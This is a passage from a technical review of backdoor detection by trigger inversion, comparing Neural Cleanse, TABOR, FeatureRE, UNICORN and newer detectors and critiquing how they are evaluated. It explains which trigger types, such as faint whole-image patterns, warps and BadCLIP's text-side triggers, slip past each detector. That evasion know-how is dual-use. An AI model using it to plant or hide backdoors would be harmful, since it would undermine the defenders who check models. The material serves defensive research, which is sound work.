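Removing a term can also understate its value if another term has the same effect. Total variation and the topological loss both discourage isolated specks. If either is enough on its own, removing just one changes nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The ablation of the topological loss had this weakness because it kept the penalty on the mask's spread. Adding each term separately to the original objective would show the overlap.

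A trigger with a higher ASR isn't necessarily better if it is also larger. Tao and colleagues therefore cut the Neural Cleanse triggers down to the size of their own. They also trimmed their own triggers until the ASR matched, then compared the sizes.

Cutting a finished trigger is hard on Neural Cleanse, though. Its search never looked for the best trigger of the smaller size, and it might have found a better one with a larger λ. A fairer method is to run both objectives with several values of λ and compare the results over the whole range. For example, with invented numbers:

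| Mask size | ASR without P | ASR with P |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 75% |
| 40 | 85% | 90% |
| 80 | 97% | 97% |

At a mask size of 40, P raises the ASR by 5 points. At an ASR of 85%, it reduces the mask size from 40 to about 33. Testing only at an ASR of 97% would suggest that P has no effect, while testing only at a mask size of 20 would overstate its benefit.

The ASR should come from images that the search hasn't used. Tao and colleagues required both searches to reach 90% ASR on 100 CIFAR-10 images, so comparing them on those images alone would have hidden most of the gap that appeared on the test set.

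A test needs clean models as well as backdoored ones, because otherwise a penalty that makes the scan more suspicious of every model looks like an improvement. TABOR used five clean models, which was too few. An experimenter would need to test 59 clean models without a false alarm to rule out a false alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence.

The clean models should also resemble the backdoored ones, or the scan results may reflect differences in architecture or training. *TARE* (2026), an evaluation of backdoor defences, runs each defence on a never-poisoned twin of the attacked model. For Neural Cleanse, it reports the share of twins in which the detector flags a backdoor and how much the unnecessary repair harms the model. Twins would work well for testing penalty terms, because if a term shrinks the target class's mask by the same amount in both models, the backdoor did not cause the shrinkage.

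A penalty that favours compact patches will look good if every planted trigger is a compact patch, so the experiment should vary the trigger's size, shape and position independently. TABOR's experiments did not vary shape and position independently. Three sizes, three shapes and three positions make 27 combinations, so five models for each would require 135 backdoored models. Training that many is manageable for small networks such as traffic-sign classifiers, but it is a lot for large ones. The results should list each combination separately, because an average can hide a type of trigger that the penalty makes harder to find.

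**Tuning on other models.** The experimenter has to choose μ, the weight of P, and often a detection threshold as well. Choosing them on the test models inflates the result. Suppose someone tries 20 settings on 20 models, and each setting has a true accuracy of 80%. If the errors were independent, the best setting would score 95% or more about three times in four. In practice, settings tested on the same models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

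Guo and colleagues describe their weights as "optimal hyperparameters manually identified" and don't mention a separate set of models for finding them, so some of TABOR's advantage over Neural Cleanse may come from tuning. Jindal and colleagues used the same detection threshold of 2 on all ten datasets, which avoids this problem for the threshold. They suggest that users with a few labelled models calibrate the threshold on those and leave it fixed.

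*TARE* points out a related problem with a defence that prunes neurons. The experimenter chooses the pruning threshold by the attack success rate on the test set. A clean twin has no backdoor to remove, so for that model the choice depends only on noise in the false positives.

### Results from the TrojAI rounds

TrojAI avoided several of these problems by running the teams' detectors on clean and backdoored models that the organisers had withheld. The table shows the trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues report for three teams. The first number is the AUC, and the second is the cross-entropy of the probabilities the team assigned to each model having a backdoor. Lower cross-entropy is better, and answering 50% for every model would give 0.69.

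| Image classification round | Purdue and UMass | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | not listed | not listed |
| August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| September 2022 | not listed | 0.86 / 0.48 | not listed |

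Two teams reached an AUC of about 0.9 in several rounds, which is good evidence that scanners built around trigger inversion can work on a large and varied collection of models. AUC alone isn't enough to judge a detector, because it measures only how well the detector ranks models. Indiana's detector ranked them better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, so it must have given some very confident wrong answers. Assigning every model a 50% probability would have given a lower cross-entropy.

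These results compare whole systems, so they can't show what a single penalty contributed. SRI's work included the topological loss, the diversity loss and a classifier trained on labelled models. The Purdue and UMass team developed K-Arm, which selects the class to search next, and EX-RAY, which discards natural triggers after the search. The table lists results by team, so a difference of 0.03 between two teams could come from any of these parts or from the tuning.

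EX-RAY comes closest to testing a single component, because Reese and colleagues added the same check to several scanners. They report that it raised accuracy by 17% to 41% for ABS, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2% to 15% for a scanner from SRI. A component evidently helps more when the scanner makes many errors of the kind it corrects. The benefit also depends on the models. Reese and colleagues say that natural triggers are common when the developer hasn't used adversarial training, as in the second round, so a method for removing them can help more there.

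The choice of test models can also make a detector that has learned the peculiarities of one collection look as good as a more general one. In an early object-detection round, all the models used one dataset and two architectures, which Reese and colleagues say favoured detectors trained on labelled models. ODSCAN came second in that round with an AUC of 0.951, just behind a customized version of itself. In a later round with more varied datasets and architectures, ODSCAN came first with 0.926, and the next detector was 21.4% behind.

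Reese and colleagues add that trigger inversion often needs a lot of computation and careful tuning before it converges on a meaningful pattern. They also say it assumes a consistent trigger that is small in the model's feature space, and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger looks like ordinary image content.

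## When the real trigger does not fit the penalty

Every penalty in a trigger search is based on an assumption about the triggers attackers plant. The penalty rules out wrong triggers when the assumption holds, but otherwise it raises the loss of the planted trigger and moves the search away from it. The table lists the assumption behind each term discussed so far and a kind of trigger that violates it.

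| Belief about the trigger | Where it enters | A trigger that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| It is small | ‖M‖₁, R₁ | A large patch |
| It is one compact piece | R₂, total variation, topological loss | Two patches in opposite corners |
| It is opaque | R₄, Σ M(1 − M) | A faint pattern over the whole image |
| It lies off the object | R₃ | A sticker in the middle of a sign |
| It puts the same colours in the same place on every image | The stamping formula | A warp or a change of style |

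The last assumption is harder to relax than the others because it isn't a penalty whose weight can be lowered. For the others, suppose the trigger is a cartoon cat blended into the whole photograph at 10% strength. The stamping formula can express this exactly, with M = 0.1 everywhere and the cat as Δ. But on a 32×32 image this mask sums to 102, nearly three times as much as a solid 6×6 square, and Σ M(1 − M) is 92, compared with 0 for the square. The terms therefore penalize the correct trigger heavily.

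Stamping can reproduce only some colour filters. A filter that lowers the contrast by 20% and adds a tint is the same as a mask of 0.2 with the tint as its pattern. A filter that raises the contrast would need a negative mask, and one that turns the photograph black and white mixes the colour channels, which stamping can't do.

However, the search only has to find some change that has the same effect as the planted trigger. The two-tanh search detected the published WaNet models in this way. Reese and colleagues suggest that an approximate trigger may work because the output of a backdoored model often changes slowly around images that carry the trigger.

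Jindal and colleagues report their CLIP results by attack, with ten backdoored models for each. The two-tanh search identified the target class in all ten models with a blended trigger but in only two of the ten with a warp. Neural Cleanse identified it in two of the blended-trigger models and one of the warp models. CLIP-Inspector also looks for a single fixed pattern, but it lets the pattern cover the whole image faintly, and it identified the target class in all ten blended-trigger models and eight of the warp models. Because CLIP-Inspector also uses a different loss and score, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the size penalty, but it does show that a fixed pattern can expose most of these warps.

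### TABOR's reply

An attacker could try to evade detection by using a trigger that is very large or hides the object. Guo and colleagues reply that a person or a separate model checking the incoming images would notice such a trigger. The separate model can be small and not very accurate, as long as the attacker can't tamper with it. In their view, the penalties still help because they make the attacker's job harder.

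For a large opaque patch, the argument is reasonable if somebody checks the inputs. But nobody looks at every frame from a car's camera, and an automatic check may not work either. STRIP, a detector that examines incoming images by how much the model's predictions vary, fails when the trigger is near the centre of the image or overlaps the main object, according to *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. This is one of the two cases that Guo and colleagues want to leave to such a detector.

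The reply fails for faint triggers, which can be large without being easy to see. BadCLIP, one of the attacks in the CLIP test, can change every pixel, but by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels. Its trigger covers the whole image, including the object, without hiding any of it. The structural similarity (SSIM) between images with and without the trigger is 0.96, where 1 means identical, and the average ASR over ten datasets was 98.5%. SSIM is a formula, not a test with people, but a reviewer who glances at these images is unlikely to notice anything.

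Guo and colleagues also offer a fallback, NC++, for users who don't trust the assumptions. It drops TABOR's penalties and keeps only its score. This should help with a large or central patch, but not with a filter or warp that the stamping formula can't express, unless the search finds a substitute. They tested only regularly shaped triggers and left other types to future work, so NC++ remains largely untested on the triggers it is meant for.

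### FeatureRE: a trigger that looks the same inside the model

FeatureRE, the detector from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, replaces the assumption about pixels with one about internal features. A warp changes different pixels in every image, but if the backdoor works on all of them, some features inside the model should take nearly the same values across them, and those values should produce the target class whatever else is in the image.

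With f(x) = h(g(x)) split at the last convolutional layer, FeatureRE looks for an image-changing network F and a feature mask m that minimize

ℓ(yₜ, h((1 − m) ⊙ g(x) + m ⊙ t))

where t is the average of m ⊙ g(F(x)) over the clean images. In other words, F alters the pictures, t records what the selected features look like afterwards, and the loss measures whether pasting t into the features of an ordinary picture makes the model output class t's candidate label yₜ. Three limits apply:

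- ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁ keeps the altered picture close to the original.
- std(m ⊙ g(F(x))) ≤ τ₂ keeps the selected features nearly constant from picture to picture.
- ‖m‖ ≤ τ₃ limits the mask to 5% of the features.

Suppose the mask selects one feature, and its values for an altered car, frog and ship are 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9. Their standard deviation is 0.08, well below the default limit of 0.25. If the values were 2, 5 and 8, the standard deviation would be about 2.4, and the search would have to change F or m.

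FeatureRE applies each penalty only while the search exceeds the corresponding limit, whereas Neural Cleanse penalizes every pixel in the trigger. This suits filters and warps, but it suits big patches less well because the first limit, τ₁, is on mean squared error. On CIFAR-10, the default τ₁ of 0.15 allows a change of about 20 brightness levels at every pixel, while a white square on a mid-grey picture reaches the same limit at about 5×5 pixels. FeatureRE therefore still assumes that triggers are small, but it measures their size differently from Neural Cleanse.

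The patch in the FeatureRE experiments was 3×3. For each of four attacks on CIFAR-10, the test used 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, with ten clean images per class for the search. These are the detection accuracies, where 50% is no better than guessing:

| Trigger | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 yellow patch | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Instagram colour filter | 83% | 50% | 93% |
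| Warp (WaNet) | 78% | 73% | 93% |
| A different pattern for each image | 58% | 55% | 95% |

TABOR scored 53%, 50% and 50% on the last three. The gain on these attacks is large, but there is none for the patch. Some of the gain may not come from the objective, because FeatureRE also runs the EX-RAY comparison of features to separate planted triggers from natural ones, while the baselines ran with their default settings. The experiments don't include FeatureRE without that check.

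Looser limits catch more backdoors but raise more false alarms. On the attack with a different pattern for each image, a τ₁ of 0.05 found 18 of 20 backdoors with no false alarms, and a τ₁ of 0.35 found all 20 with three false alarms. The position of the split matters more. Average accuracy over the four attacks rose from 86.5% with a split at the 9th layer to 94.75% at the last convolutional layer. At the 13th layer, accuracy was 98% for the patch but only 85% for the per-image trigger. This fits *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), a method for repairing predictions at run time, which argues that simple triggers may become a consistent shift in the model's features in early layers, while more structured ones may do so only in deeper layers.

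The new assumption can also fail. Accuracy was lower, at 85%, for a clean-label attack, in which the attacker leaves the poisoned images correctly labeled. The suspected reason is that the model mixes the trigger's features with those of the target class. When an attacker trained CIFAR-10 models to violate the assumption, accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, though the models also lost seven points of accuracy on clean images.

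A scan took about 9 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 hours on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with K-Arm choosing which classes to search first.

### UNICORN: searching for the space as well

UNICORN keeps the mask and the pattern but applies them somewhere other than the pixels. Its stamped image is

x̃ = Q((1 − M) ⊙ P(x) + M ⊙ Δ)

where the network P converts the picture into another representation and Q converts it back. If both leave the picture unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. But suppose P separates the overall tint of a photograph from everything else. Overwriting the tint then takes only a small mask, although every pixel of the final image changes. The search learns P and Q along with the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to know in advance which representation the attacker used.

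Wang and colleagues minimize, in the UNICORN paper,

ℓ(yₜ, f(x̃)) + w₁‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ + w₂‖M‖ − w₃ SSIM(x̃, x) + w₄ L_dis

The w₁ term makes Q undo P on clean pictures. The w₂ term limits the mask to 10% of the new representation, and the w₃ term asks for a structural similarity of at least 0.85 between the stamped and the original picture. The last term, for disentanglement, resembles FeatureRE's loss:

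L_dis = ℓ(yₜ, h(m′ ⊙ g(x̃) + (1 − m′) ⊙ g(x′))) + ‖m′‖

Here m′ selects up to 10% of the model's features, and x′ is a different clean picture. The selected features of the stamped picture must produce the target class even when all the other features come from x′. As in FeatureRE, each weight is zero while its limit is met. Otherwise w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ are 200, 10, 10 and 1.

The first of these constraints requires Q to undo P only on clean images, so Q can still respond to a tiny stamp by redrawing the whole image. A small mask therefore no longer guarantees a small change, and the similarity term has to keep the image recognizable. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the contents of the image become hard to make out without that term.

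They tested eight attacks: a patch, a blended image, a pattern of sine waves, three colour filters, WaNet, and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels. The detection test covers three of the eight on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of 20 backdoored models each method found, and how many of 20 clean ones it flagged:

| Method | Patch | Colour filter | Warp | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
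| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Topological loss | 18 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

TABOR flagged as many clean models as models with warping triggers, so its flags did not help tell the two apart. UNICORN succeeded on the filter trigger and most of the warping triggers, but on patch triggers it did no better than Neural Cleanse and took 2.7 times as long.

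UNICORN classifies a model as backdoored if the recovered trigger for any class has an ASR above 90% on new images. This works well on the ResNet18 networks in the detection test because the recovered triggers all reached at least 94%. But in five of the 88 combinations of attack, network and dataset, including WaNet on two networks, the ASR fell below 90%, so the same threshold would have classified those models as clean.

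In an ablation on one network, removing the disentanglement term lowered the average ASR of the recovered triggers from 94% to about 65%. But adding that term to plain Neural Cleanse raised detection of the filter only from 52.5% to 55%, a difference of one model in 40. The term evidently needs a search that can express the trigger.

The defender also still has to guess roughly how large the trigger is, now in a space with no natural unit of size. Wang and colleagues measure fidelity by the cosine similarity between the features that the planted and recovered triggers produce. For a 3×3 patch, it was 0.88 with the default 10% limit on the mask and 0.46 with a 1% limit. For a 9×9 patch, it was 0.77 with a 10% limit and only 0.79 with a 20% limit.

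BAN, by Xu and colleagues, adds a second source of evidence to feature-space inversion. It slightly changes the model's weights in the direction that most reduces accuracy on clean images. A backdoored model then starts to assign images from every class to the target class, while a clean model makes fewer mistakes when its weights are changed by the same amount.

### Tests from 2026

Results from 2026 confirm that pixel searches are weak against some triggers. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) found that Neural Cleanse performed poorly on WaNet, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still lists blended and warped triggers as ones that Neural Cleanse can miss.

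The feature-space designs look less reliable than their own papers suggest. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored models, with 12 network architectures and 20 kinds of trigger. Among the existing detectors they tested, none that needs data found more than 45.33% of the backdoors. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE both need data, and FeatureRE's average accuracy in its own experiments was 93%. Accuracy also counts clean models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

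Yu and colleagues fault detectors that suit particular attacks and whose designers evaluate them on a few fixed combinations of dataset, model and trigger. They are promoting their own detector and may not have tuned the older ones for each setting. But a defender scanning an unfamiliar model can't tune a detector for its trigger either.

They also give a reason to doubt the assumption behind FeatureRE and UNICORN. When they plotted the features of clean and triggered images, the two groups were clearly separate in some models but overlapped in others, including one with a blended trigger and one with BppAttack. This evidence is only suggestive, because reducing hundreds of features to two dimensions could hide a few constant ones. Jindal and colleagues describe backdoored CLIP models in which the assumption should fail completely. The trigger hardly changes the image features and acts on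 the text side of the model instead, so a search of the image features would find little.

Cost is the other problem. Yu and colleagues put a Neural Cleanse scan of a 250-class model at over 8 days. If UNICORN's factor of 2.7 holds at that size, it would need about three weeks. (Jindal and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 50 classes in 6 hours, so these figures depend heavily on the model and the settings.)

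Yu and colleagues' detector, DFBScanner, looks for unusual weights in the model's last layer instead of searching for a trigger. It takes about a millisecond and found 97.17% of the backdoors, with 0.95% false alarms. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related detector that feeds random numbers into the last part of the network and checks whether one class comes up too often. On more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, it found 99.03% of the backdoored ones, with 2.11% false alarms, in about 13 milliseconds per model.

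### Losing the picture

Neural Cleanse and TABOR return something a person can look at. If the mask shows a yellow square in the top right corner, an analyst can search the training set or camera footage for the square, or print it and test it. If the mask shows antlers or the border of a traffic sign, the analyst can suspect a natural trigger.

FeatureRE returns a network and a list of features. The analyst can run a photograph through the network and compare the result with the original, but the difference may be faint and vary from one photograph to the next. BTI-DBF, which also regenerates the image, has the same drawback. Fidelity measures also compare triggers in feature space, where high similarity means that the model reacts to both triggers in the same way, though the triggers may look different.

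UNICORN loses less information about the trigger's shape and position. For a patch backdoor, the stamped images shown by Wang and colleagues have a yellow mark in the same corner as the planted one. For filters and warps, the whole image changes, which matches the planted trigger because it has no shape or position either. But the analyst can't read the mask directly, because it applies to the learned representation and makes sense only after Q has converted it back into an image.

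Repairing a backdoored model doesn't necessarily require an image of the trigger. FeatureRE reverses the sign of the features that its mask selects, and in five test settings this cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Detectors that examine only the end of the network indicate whether the model has a backdoor and which class it targets. Finding out what the trigger looks like, or whether anybody planted it, would still require an inversion, but for one class instead of 250.
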